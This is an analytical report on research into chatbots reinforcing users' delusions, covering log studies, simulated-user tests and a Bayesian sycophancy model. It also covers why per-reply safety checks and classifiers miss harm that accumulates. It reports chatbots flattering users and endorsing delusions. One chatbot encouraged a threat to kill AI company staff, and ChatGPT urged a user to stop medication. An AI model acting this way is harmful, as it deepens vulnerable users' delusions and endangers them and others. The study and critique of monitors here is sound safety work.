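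Affection may keep people talking, but this equation can't show that it does. At any given fraction of a conversation, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. Halfway through, 50 messages remain in a conversation of 100, and 500 in one of 1,000. So β₁ measures whether romantic messages are more common in long conversations than in short ones. They would also be more common if long conversations led to romance, or if people who wanted a romantic role-play planned to talk for longer.

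The researchers also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high. This is consistent with chatbots returning affection and claiming to be able to feel it. But the usual odds are an average over the whole collection, including users who discussed physics for months and never expressed romantic interest. Romantic replies make up about a fifth of all the chatbots' messages but only 9.1 per cent for the average participant, so a few heavy users must account for a large share of them. Some of the 7.4-fold difference reflects how romantic conversations differ from others, and would appear even if no message affected the next.

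### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 82 of the 133 flagged as expressing thoughts of violence against others. The researchers then tallied how the chatbot responded within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
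|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act, or referred the user to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted to burn them after that, do it with her beside him.

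The contrast between the two columns is striking. Developers have put a lot of work into suicide, and it is plausible that they have put less into threats against other people. The exact percentages deserve less trust. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but left the chatbots' replies to Gemini, and in the validation sample the human majority confirmed only three of its ten matches for encouraging violence and three of ten for discouraging it. The sample is also narrower than 82 messages suggests, because only two participants wrote five or more of the violent ones. (In one passage the paper gives 17 per cent for encouraging violence, but its chart and the later summary both give 33.3.)

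A larger problem, which affects every number in the study, is the lack of comparable logs from people who used the same chatbots as heavily and stayed well. All 19 participants had come to harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. GPT-4o may have affirmed people who stayed well in 65 per cent of its replies too. If so, affirmation alone wouldn't explain who comes to harm, although it could still harm the few who are vulnerable to it. Similarly, all 19 treated the chatbot as sentient, but without a comparison this doesn't show how risky that belief is. OpenAI and its competitors hold the conversations that would make a comparison possible.

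### Measuring influence in each direction

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's messages to study who influences whom. For each message, they kept only the label for whether it endorsed a delusion, and tried to predict that label from the earlier ones. Each side's messages can affect the other side's later messages and its own, which gives four possible paths of influence.

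For the chatbot's next reply, the equation is

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability that the reply endorses a delusion divided by the probability that it doesn't. The constant α sets the starting level. The quantity z₁ is a running total of the user's delusional messages so far, and z₂ is the same for the chatbot's own. Each total fades as the conversation moves on:

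new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

where u is the number of delusional messages since the last update, usually 0 or 1. A large λ means that a message soon stops mattering, while a large β means that it matters a lot at first. An equation of the same form predicts the user's next message.

The researchers estimated all of these numbers from the logs. The first column below, derived from their estimates, shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that the next message on that path is also delusional. The half-life is the number of turns, counted on the side being influenced, before the effect falls by half. The last column shows the average factor by which the accumulated effect multiplied the odds at any given moment.

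| Path | Effect on the next message | Half-life | Built-up effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 turns | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | 0.81 turns | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | × 2.1 | 2.40 turns | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later replies | × 2.6 | 2.52 turns | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user has the strongest immediate effect, but that effect is almost gone two replies later. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies lasts longer and adds up to the largest of the four effects overall. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going after the user sets it spinning.

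For a participant with average values, the equation implies that the chatbot's next reply has about a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion if no earlier message was delusional. The chance rises to 21 per cent if the user's latest message was delusional, to 17 per cent if the chatbot's previous reply was, and to 41 per cent if both were. After a long unbroken run of delusional replies from the chatbot, it is about 81 per cent even if the user has said nothing delusional. A user who begins to doubt the delusion would then get little help from the chatbot, much as Brooks got reassurance each time he asked for a reality check.

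The researchers also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot did not influence the user, which would be correct if chatbots only echoed what users told them. This version fitted the data clearly worse. The usual test statistic for comparing the two versions was 2,988, and a value of about 8 would have made the difference significant.

That result shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Economists call this Granger causality, but it does not prove that the chatbot's messages influence the user's. The main difficulty is that the topic of a conversation could also produce this pattern, because the equation has a separate starting level for each participant but not for each conversation. Suppose a man has one chat about recipes and another about his cosmic mission. Any delusional message is then a sign of which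 chat it comes from, so it predicts more delusional messages from both sides, whether or not either side influences the other. The topic could also partly explain why the chatbot appears consistent with itself.

Gemini's labelling may add to this by making messages appear more dependent on one another than they are. It was given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous message delusional when the earlier ones were.

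Even so, other evidence supports both halves of the loop. The replay tests were experiments on the chatbot, comparing shorter and longer histories. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the agreeable model made users more certain that they were in the right. But being too sure of one's side in a quarrel is far from believing in a secret mission, and researchers could not ethically run the same experiment with delusions.

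If a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said matters as much as it appears to, making chatbots less flattering would solve only part of the problem. A chatbot that has stopped praising the user can still defend its earlier claims. It would also need to be able to retract them, which tests that start with an empty conversation never require.

### Simulated users

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by simulating the user. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from Reddit posts written in April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They chose 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group consisted of people who posted in forums about subjects such as cooking and engineering but not about mental health. The researchers matched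 the two groups on how much they wrote and on their writing style. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, received five posts by each person and imitated that person in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 or one of two small open models, LLaMA-8B and Qwen-8B.

The researchers scored each turn from 0 to 1 with a program they had trained to tell posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second. With GPT-5, the average score was 0.75 for the delusion-prone group and 0.37 for the others. The paper also describes the difference as 233 per cent, which these averages don't explain, since one is about double the other. The gap between the groups is unsurprising, given how the researchers chose them. It matters more that, with all three models, the score rose during the conversation for the delusion-prone group and fell slightly for the others.

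The score rose fastest when the discussion turned to whether reality is fake or a simulation, the subject on which Eugene Torres's conversation went wrong. Replies on this subject often included remarks such as the point that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories, which is true and would be useful to a philosophy student.

Shimgekar and colleagues then gave the model the score of the user's latest message before each reply and asked it to respond accordingly. With only this change, scores fell about as fast as they had previously risen. When a simulated user said that a forum's moderators were secretly talking about him, the model had earlier called this alarming and asked whether he had noticed other patterns. Given the score, it said it couldn't know the moderators' intentions and offered to explain how moderation works.

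The study shows that a conversation can drift towards delusional language without a person becoming ill, because language models wrote both sides. This also limits what it can show about real users. If language models tend to stay consistent with their own earlier text, GPT-5-nano would do so when playing the user, and the rise could come from two models settling into a shared style. A real person may get tired, spend time with family, or remember having been wrong before, any of which could interrupt the drift.

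The score also partly measures topic. The program learned to recognise delusional language partly from forums on depersonalisation. People with this condition feel detached from themselves, but they usually know that the feeling is misleading and may have no delusions. A conversation that moved from a vague worry to a sensible discussion of depersonalisation might therefore get a higher score. The comparison group is also flawed, because some of its conversations came from existing collections of chats between people and chatbots.

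### A user who reasons perfectly

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether people fall into such a loop only because they reason badly. The user in the model makes no reasoning errors and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

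Vaccines are safe, but the user in the example starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that they are dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 60 per cent of cases and says the opposite in the rest.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Since vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, it would be the other way round.
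3. The bot picks one fact to report. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random, truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

An inventing bot can make up a fact when neither of the two facts it has suits the user, while a strictly factual bot can only choose between those two. A naive user believes that the bot always picks at random. An informed user knows everything about how the bot works except π, which she has to estimate from its behaviour.

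The bot only supports whatever the user said last and does not aim to persuade her of anything. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which her confidence in the false claim reaches a set threshold (99 per cent in their simulations) within a set number of rounds (100). They ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

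#### Twelve messages

Suppose that a naive user says vaccines are dangerous and the bot reports a fact that points to danger. Such a fact has a probability of 3/5 if they are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. She started at 50 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 1. After n such messages in a row, her odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1 and her belief is

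1.5ⁿ ÷ (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

The first message raises her confidence to 60 per cent, the second to 69 and the third to 77. It reaches 92 per cent after six messages, 98.9 after eleven and more than 99 after twelve. Each message carries the same weight, and none has to be alarming by itself, so the rise is hard to detect with checks that judge one message at a time.

The first step of each round makes such a run likely, because the surer the user is of the false opinion, the more often she states it and the more often the bot supports it. If an inventing bot is always sycophantic, the first confirmation has a probability of 50 per cent, the second 60, the third 69, and so on. Multiplying the twelve probabilities gives about 9 per cent, so roughly one user in eleven goes straight from complete uncertainty to near-certainty in something false, without a single message to the contrary. Others take a less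 direct route, but in the end half of all users become convinced of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending largely on what they happened to say in the first few rounds.

If the bot is never sycophantic, a spiral can happen only if, by chance, many more facts seem to confirm the false belief than contradict it. The chance that confirmations ever outnumber contrary facts by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent.

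### Inventing bots, factual bots and informed users

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing bot | Spirals increase with π, up to 50% of conversations | Far fewer; above the rate for an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, then decreasing |
| Factual bot | Fewer than with the inventing bot, but still increasing with π | Fewer than for the naive user; above the rate for an impartial bot from π = 0.2, and increasing |

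Actual chatbots probably fall in the middle of the range. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 70 per cent for π in leading models. Their settings imply that, at 60 per cent, an inventing bot would lead about 36 per cent of naive users into a spiral.

Another bot invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Among naive users, it caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic bot that invents facts, at every level above zero. Invented facts therefore do some harm even when they are random, and more when they match the user's beliefs.

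A factual bot can also strengthen a user's false belief, even though a hundred true facts ought to bring her closer to the truth. If the bot is always sycophantic and the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her whenever at least one of its two facts points to danger, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent. If she says that they are safe, it reports a danger only when both facts point that way, with a probability of (2/5)² = 16 per cent. At 50 per cent belief, the average probability that it reports a danger is 40 per cent, the same as for an impartial bot. But once she is about 71 per cent sure of the false claim, the next fact is more likely to confirm it than to contradict it, and three confirmations take her beyond that point. Under these settings, about 15 per cent of naive users would spiral without ever reading a false statement.

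Companies often try to reduce fabricated claims by having a chatbot find and cite sources. Results from the model suggest that this helps, but a chatbot with good citations could still mislead a user by mentioning sources selectively.

Informed users do much better. They notice when the inventing bot agrees with nearly everything and disregard its reports, so the rate falls at high values of π. A factual bot's bias is harder to detect, because selecting facts leaves less evidence than inventing them. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the strategy.

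They conclude that warning users reduces spirals but doesn't eliminate them, which is correct but gives little idea of how small the remaining risk is. A user who starts at 50 per cent and has a correct picture of the bot is well calibrated: when she is 99 per cent sure, she is right about 99 times out of 100. Her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of something false is therefore at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π that she considered possible. For a naive user, who believes that the bot is impartial, the risk is tens of per cent, so most of the danger in the model comes from that mistaken belief. The naive user is one of the title's "ideal Bayesians" only in the sense that she reasons correctly from her mistake.

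A warning label may not work as well on people as it does on the model's simulated users. The informed user in the model knows the bot's whole method and keeps a running estimate of its flattery. Brooks and Torres both came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them, but both carried on. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the agreeable chatbot was objective, as the model's naive user does.

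### How far the model fits real conversations

The user in the model learns about vaccines only from the bot, whereas a real user can also learn from a doctor, family and a newspaper. If the modelled user also got one fact per round from an impartial outside source, with the same weight of 1.5, that fact would move her towards the truth by an average of a fifth of a step, where a step is the effect of one confirming message. A bot that is always sycophantic and invents facts moves her away from the truth by an average of 2p − 1 steps, where p is her belief in the false claim. The two effects balance at p = 60 per cent, and below that she moves towards the truth on average. When she is almost certain of the false claim, it would take five outside facts to offset each message from the bot.

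In this model, other sources help most early, before the user is convinced, and isolation is most dangerous then. A single strong piece of evidence can still work later. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true cancels about seventeen confirming messages. The answer Gemini gave Brooks in a fresh chat seems to have been about that strong. But a real chatbot can weaken the outside evidence that should correct the user by reinterpreting it. The bot in the model never comments on such evidence, whereas ChatGPT explained away both the experts' silence and the doubts of Brooks's brother.

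The twelve-message path also depends on the user treating every message as fresh evidence, though twelve compliments on the same theory are hardly independent. If she gave each confirmation half the weight of the one before, her odds would never exceed 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, and her belief would level off at 69 per cent. But chatbots do supply new material, such as a formula or another historical precedent, which may keep people from discounting the repetition. No one has measured how much weight users give to repeated agreement.

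Chandra and colleagues also report that a user who is initially more confident of the truth spirals less often, although the pattern across the different bots stays the same. A user who starts with a 1 per cent belief in the false claim would need 23 confirmations in a row to reach 99 per cent, and she would seldom voice the claim for the bot to confirm. Few people start out evenly undecided about a claim as outlandish as having broken the encryption that protects the world's banks. The model describes how a user who already finds a false claim plausible can become convinced of it, but it explains little about how an outlandish idea comes to seem plausible. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT supplied much of the idea.

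The model may overestimate how often users give up a false belief, because its bot keeps no record of what it has said. If a user wavers and says that vaccines are probably safe, a sycophantic bot agrees, and her doubt can grow as easily as her fear did. Real chatbots have their own earlier claims in the context, and judging by the log data, those claims seem to strongly influence later replies. If the simulated bot also tried to stay consistent with what it had said, fewer users would probably recover.

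Finally, a delusion in the psychiatric sense persists despite contrary evidence, but the modelled user who is 99 per cent certain would return to 50 per cent after twelve messages pointing the other way. The model therefore fits Brooks, who eventually accepted a good argument, better than Stein-Erik Soelberg, who ended a friendship over a disagreement.

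## Why checks on single replies miss the harm

In the calculation with the modelled user, twelve replies of equal weight took her from complete uncertainty about a false claim to near-certainty that it was true. A safeguard that judges one reply at a time could fail to stop this for several reasons. It may not receive the earlier messages that make a reply dangerous, or it may receive them and still find nothing seriously wrong with any single reply. It may also flag replies repeatedly without anyone responding. Accounts of the 2025 cases often don't distinguish these failures, though each needs a different remedy.

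### From a message to a flag

In April 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a set of checks for single messages in a conversation. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used them in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations. Each check is a question for a language model, such as whether the assistant used a pet name or claimed to be sentient. The model receives part of a conversation with the last message tagged, and instructions to judge only that message, using the earlier ones as context. It answers yes, no or unsure.

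Other checks receive less text and give a finer score. The program that Shimgekar and colleagues used to measure delusional language takes a single message, converts it into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and computes a probability from them. If the score passes the company's threshold, the product may block the reply or intervene in another way, or it may only store the score without the user noticing.

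Dangerous messages are rare, which makes it hard to pick a threshold for flagging them. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, indicate possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. In a test on forum posts, Shimgekar's program found 88 per cent of the delusion-related ones, and the published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged between 2 and 6 per cent of the others. Even at 2 per cent, in a million messages it would catch 88 of the 100 and flag about 20,000 harmless ones. Chats differ from forum posts, so the error rates could be quite different. But a company that intervened at every flag would mostly be interrupting people who are well, so it has good reason to set the threshold high.

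### Missing context

Some replies are harmful only because of what the user said earlier. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user mentions having just lost a job and asks about tall bridges in New York. A list of bridges would be a good answer for a tourist, so a check that receives only the list has no basis for blocking it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same problem and reports that new training reduced it. In internal tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. The post doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 per cent improvement could mean going from 20 safe responses in a hundred to 30, or from 60 to 90.

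A check that runs on each message can still take the earlier conversation into account. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a small feasibility study, used Claude Opus 4.1 to decide after every message whether a conversation had become parasocial, meaning that the user was forming a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. This design falls between a check on single replies and a check on whole conversations, because it passes or fails one message at a time but always bases the decision on the whole preceding dialogue.

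Checking a long conversation with full context takes a lot of computation. If the check rereads everything after each message, it processes 1 + 2 + … + n messages in total, or n(n + 1)/2. For 200 messages that makes 20,100, about a hundred times as many as if it read each message once. The history may also sway the evaluator as it sways some chatbots, although the evaluator has an easier task because it only has to judge the conversation, not continue it. In the feasibility study, a model that is arguably prone to parasocial relationships also seemed able to detect them.

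### Effects that add up

More context would not help if every reply does only a little harm. The twelve confirming messages in the earlier calculation raise the user's belief from 50 per cent in shrinking steps, from 10.0 points for the first, then 9.2, 7.9 and 6.4, down to 0.4 for the last. A check set to fire at 11 points would miss all of them, even if it could measure exactly how far each reply moves her, which no real check can do. The same would be true whatever her starting belief, because a message of this weight cannot move anyone's belief by more than about 10.1 points.

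Lowering the threshold to 9 points would help this user, because the check would block the first confirmation and leave her at 50 per cent. But a user who already believes the claim at 70 per cent moves by only 7.8 points, so the check would allow each confirmation and her belief would rise to certainty. A threshold measured in points therefore gives the least protection to the people who are most convinced.

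This second problem disappears if the check measures changes in the logarithm of the odds, where every confirming message counts the same. The first problem remains. Say that a company wants to keep the total effect of n replies below a limit B, and that the effects add. If each reply may have an effect of up to t, the total can reach n × t, so the company can be sure of staying within B only if

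t ≤ B/n

Suppose an entire conversation may strengthen a user's belief by at most B, the effect of one confirming message that would raise an undecided user's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. The limit on a single reply then depends on how many replies there will be.

| Replies in the conversation | Largest rise allowed per reply, for a user at 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points |
| 12 | 0.8 points |
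| 100 | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.01 points |

In a conversation of a hundred replies, the check would have to block any reply that makes a user more than a tenth of a point surer of a false idea. Calling the question interesting could do that, and so could saying, truthfully, that some philosophers have discussed it. No classifier is nearly that precise. Checking replies for accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because even the strictly factual bot in the same model could mislead users by choosing which true facts to report.

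The argument assumes that the effects add up, but they may not. If each effect halves with every new reply, the total never exceeds 2t, so a limit of B/2 per reply keeps the total within B however long the conversation lasts. The logs of 19 harmed users offer some support for this fading, since the chatbot's apparent influence on what the user wrote next faded within a turn or two. But those estimates cover only the user's messages, and a user can still hold a belief after they stop writing about it.

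Ordinary replies also push in different directions. If a hundred replies each move a user by t, at random towards the false claim or away from it, she typically ends up about 10t from where she started. If all hundred push the same way, she moves 100t. A per-turn check that measures only the size of each step would score both conversations the same. Adding up the steps, with those away from the claim counted as negative, would easily tell them apart.

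OpenAI had some warning of this before Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi. Phang and colleagues had written that harm from repeated interactions may not occur within a single conversation, and had recommended that research shift towards longer exposure.

### Flags that nobody counts

In October 2025, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, published an analysis of more than a million words of Brooks's transcripts, with Brooks's permission. Classifiers flagged more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement", and even more for affirming Brooks's uniqueness. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, these classifiers were OpenAI's own. The company had released them as part of its research with MIT. Neither category is in the first set of 25 classifiers that Phang and colleagues describe, so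 Adler presumably used their second set, which has 53.

The rates were so high that the classifiers could clearly find something wrong without a subtle reading of the whole conversation. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025), Adler said that OpenAI could detect the excessive validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore adds that OpenAI had not said whether it was using the classifiers.

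Counting flags across a conversation can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is delusional, and that a check flags 88 per cent of the messages in such a conversation and 2 per cent of the messages in any other. After one flagged message, the chance that the conversation is delusional is only 0.4 per cent. It rises to 16 per cent after two flags in a row and 89 per cent after three. This calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are independent. They often won't be, since a novelist writing about a paranoid character might set off the check with every message, and a company would need a way to recognise such cases. Even so, three flags are much stronger evidence than one, and the software already produces them.

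The count has to take the length of the conversation into account. Phang and colleagues usually marked a conversation as positive if any one of its messages triggered a classifier. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per message, a harmless conversation of 200 messages would have an 87 per cent chance of being marked. In an appendix they offer a correction, which is the chance of finding at least one flag among K messages picked at random:

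1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number of flags, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K set at 10, two flags in 200 messages give a score of about 0.10, while 172 flags give a score of almost 1. The paper's main results use the uncorrected version for simplicity, but with the corrected score, a conversation like Brooks's would have stood out at once.

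According to a passage from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation, reprinted in the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If the complaint by Adam Raine's parents is right about the 377 flagged messages, OpenAI's software was already scoring messages for those signs.

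Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, saying that the experience had affected him severely and offering the full transcripts of his three weeks of conversation. After an automated exchange, the team told him how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for someone in Trust & Safety or the legal department. OpenAI then explained that chatbots can hallucinate and suggested giving bad replies a thumbs-down, which rates only one reply at a time.

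### The case against blaming the follow-up

Adler's result suggests that OpenAI lacked follow-up more than detection, but there is good reason to doubt this, because the classifiers measure agreement and praise, which are not dangerous in themselves and are common in the replies of OpenAI's models. Phang and colleagues intended the first set of classifiers for descriptive statistics on many conversations, and warned that it was not precise about individual ones. Neither Landymore nor Nolan gives the share of ordinary ChatGPT replies that the same classifiers would flag. If that share was 60 or 70 per cent in May 2025, when the model was flattering nearly everyone, a figure of 86 per cent would hardly stand out, and intervening at each flag would have made the product unusable.

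Also, agreement can be called "unwavering" only in comparison with earlier messages, so a classifier for it probably needs those messages. The first set of classifiers receives them, and if the second set does too, Adler's figures provide little evidence about checks that receive a reply by itself. On this view, Brooks's conversation was worrying because ChatGPT kept agreeing for three weeks while the claims grew from a thought about pi to a threat to the world's banks, and scores for praise would not reveal that growth.

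This argument weakens the case for acting on single flags but not the case for counting them. A company that counts flags over a conversation has a crude conversation-level safeguard, and it can compare the count with the rate for ordinary users. OpenAI could have made that comparison. It is uncertain whether the count would have identified Brooks early enough, because the published percentages cover a conversation of more than 200 messages and don't show how the flags were spread over it.

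The other cases also contain replies that a per-turn check should have caught, because they are alarming even with very little context. ChatGPT encouraged Eugene Torres to give up his medication, and it told Stein-Erik Soelberg that it believed his mother had tried to poison him. Missing context matters more early in the conversations, when ChatGPT gave Torres a reasonable answer about the simulation theory and gave Raine a textbook explanation of emotional numbness.

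Nolan describes another case, in which a safeguard did respond, but late. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, came to believe that he had found a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed it. On 25 April 2025 he told the chatbot that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him, but then its safety filters activated and it urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. His belief was already well established by the time his wording was explicit enough to trigger the filters.

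None of these cases clearly shows small effects adding up while every reply passes inspection. Showing that would require a log of acceptable replies and repeated measurements of what the user believed. The absence of such a case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because reporters and lawyers choose transcripts with shocking passages. A conversation without any would probably not reach the newspapers, even if the user ended up worse off.

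### Testing whole conversations

Many safety tests miss the same problems as per-turn checks. The tester sends the model a fixed list of prompts, each in a new conversation, and reports the share of acceptable replies. A model that fails one prompt in a hundred looks good on such a test, but at that rate it would fail three times on average in a conversation with 300 replies, even if its safeguards didn't weaken as the conversation grew.

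*The Psychogenic Machine* introduced a test made up of conversations. A clinician wrote sixteen scripts, each with twelve user messages in four stages. The user starts lonely, curious or anxious, begins to see hidden connections, becomes convinced, and finally wants to act. The scripts come in pairs that share their first three messages. After that, the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly in one script and hides them in plausible requests in the other.

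Au Yeung and colleagues ran all sixteen scripts on eight models and had GPT-4o-mini judge each reply in the context of the conversation so far. It scored each reply in the last three stages from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (endorses or expands it). In the last two stages, it also scored help with the harmful plan from 0 to 2 and recorded whether the reply suggested professional or social support.

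| Model | Confirms the delusion (0 to 2) | Helps with the harmful plan (0 to 2) | Suggestions of support per conversation (at most 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested any support. The models did better when the danger was suicide than when it was financial ruin, isolation or harm to other people. They also did clearly worse on the disguised scripts than on the open ones. In a disguised script about unseen connections, six of the eight models received the maximum score for confirming the delusion on every reply the judge scored. A test made of single prompts would miss this failure, since the disguised requests are meant to look harmless on their own.

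The user in these scripts can't react to the model's replies, so he becomes more delusional as the script dictates, even if the model has just given him a good argument. Spiral-Bench, which the developer Sam Paech released in 2025, has another language model play a suggestible user who responds to each reply. A judge model then reviews the twenty-turn conversations and records risky behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions or claiming to be conscious, and protective behaviour, such as pushing back. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored as the safest models and DeepSeek's R1 scored worst.

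*The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes how researchers at MIT simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases, which involved psychosis, depression, anorexia and other conditions. A co-author with a background in psychology read a random sample of the conversations to check whether they were plausible, and another AI model sorted all of them by type of harm.

These tests handle missing context well, but they do little to capture effects that build up over a conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* still scores each reply separately and averages the scores. A model that challenges the delusion four times and later endorses it four times gets the same average as one that stays neutral throughout, although the first model's user may leave the conversation convinced. The simulated users, whether scripts or language models, also have no beliefs to measure.

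### What a check on one reply can guarantee

Checking each reply separately can limit how bad any single reply gets. A filter that receives only the reply, and blocks instructions for suicide or advice to stop medication, works the same way on the thousandth message as on the first, whereas the model that writes the replies may well deteriorate over a long conversation. Some replies are also recognizably harmful without context. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes Grok telling a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis that "slipping is the point". But if the filter misses one harmful reply in a hundred, more will get through as the model produces more of them.

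Limiting the effect of each reply limits the total effect only in a short conversation. If each reply can multiply the odds a user gives a belief by no more than 1.5, someone who starts at 50 per cent cannot get past 77 per cent in three replies or 88 per cent in five, but a sixth could take her to 92 per cent. A company that relied on this check alone to keep her below 90 per cent would have to end the conversation after five replies.

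## Safeguards that read the whole conversation

A safeguard for long conversations needs information from many turns. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several measures meant for such conversations since August 2025, but some use very little of what the user and the chatbot have written, and the simplest rely only on a clock.

### Reminders, time limits and fresh starts

On 4 August 2025, ChatGPT began showing a pop-up during long sessions, telling users that they had been chatting for a while and asking whether this was a good time for a break. They could press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which announced the reminders, gives neither the session length that triggers them nor any measurement of whether people stop. A user who believes, as Allan Brooks did, that the world's banks are in danger has a strong reason to press "Keep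 chatting". Legislators in some places have since made such reminders compulsory.

Parents can set a firmer limit. Since 29 September 2025, they have been able to link their account to a teenager's and set quiet hours when ChatGPT doesn't work. But the teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the parent will be notified if that happens. Quiet hours may help a teenager sleep, but they don't change the replies, because the teenager can resume the same conversation in the morning with all its earlier turns still in the context.

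Starting a new conversation does remove those turns, and a fresh chat with Gemini helped Brooks. Whether a company should force restarts depends on the model. In Nicholls and colleagues' tests with the invented user Lee, GPT-4o became riskier as the history grew, so a restart would have undone most of the damage. But GPT-5.2 became more protective, and a restart would have removed the messages it needed to recognise Lee's delusion.

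Restarting the conversation also leaves the user's belief as strong as it was. If the product has memory, it may put the belief straight back into the context.

### Handing the conversation to another model

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon route some conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) explains that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate in the company's tests.

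Many users who had chosen GPT-4o objected when they noticed the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that routing happened "on a per-message basis" and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). So even if the router uses the whole conversation, it may switch from the cautious model to the flattering one between replies.

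In October, OpenAI (2025) said that it would instead route sensitive conversations on its non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, because that model could help more quickly. This gave up the longer reasoning that had been the original argument for routing, but the loss may have mattered little, since extra reasoning had barely any effect on GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*.

OpenAI's published results don't separate the effect of routing from that of better models. The replay tests in *DelusionEval* offer some indirect evidence that switching models in the middle of a bad conversation can help a lot. GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed a delusion, even when it continued a conversation in which another model, usually GPT-4o, had done so. Routing's weak point is its trigger. Brooks spent much of his three weeks elated, so a router that waits for acute distress might have left him with GPT-4o for most of that time.

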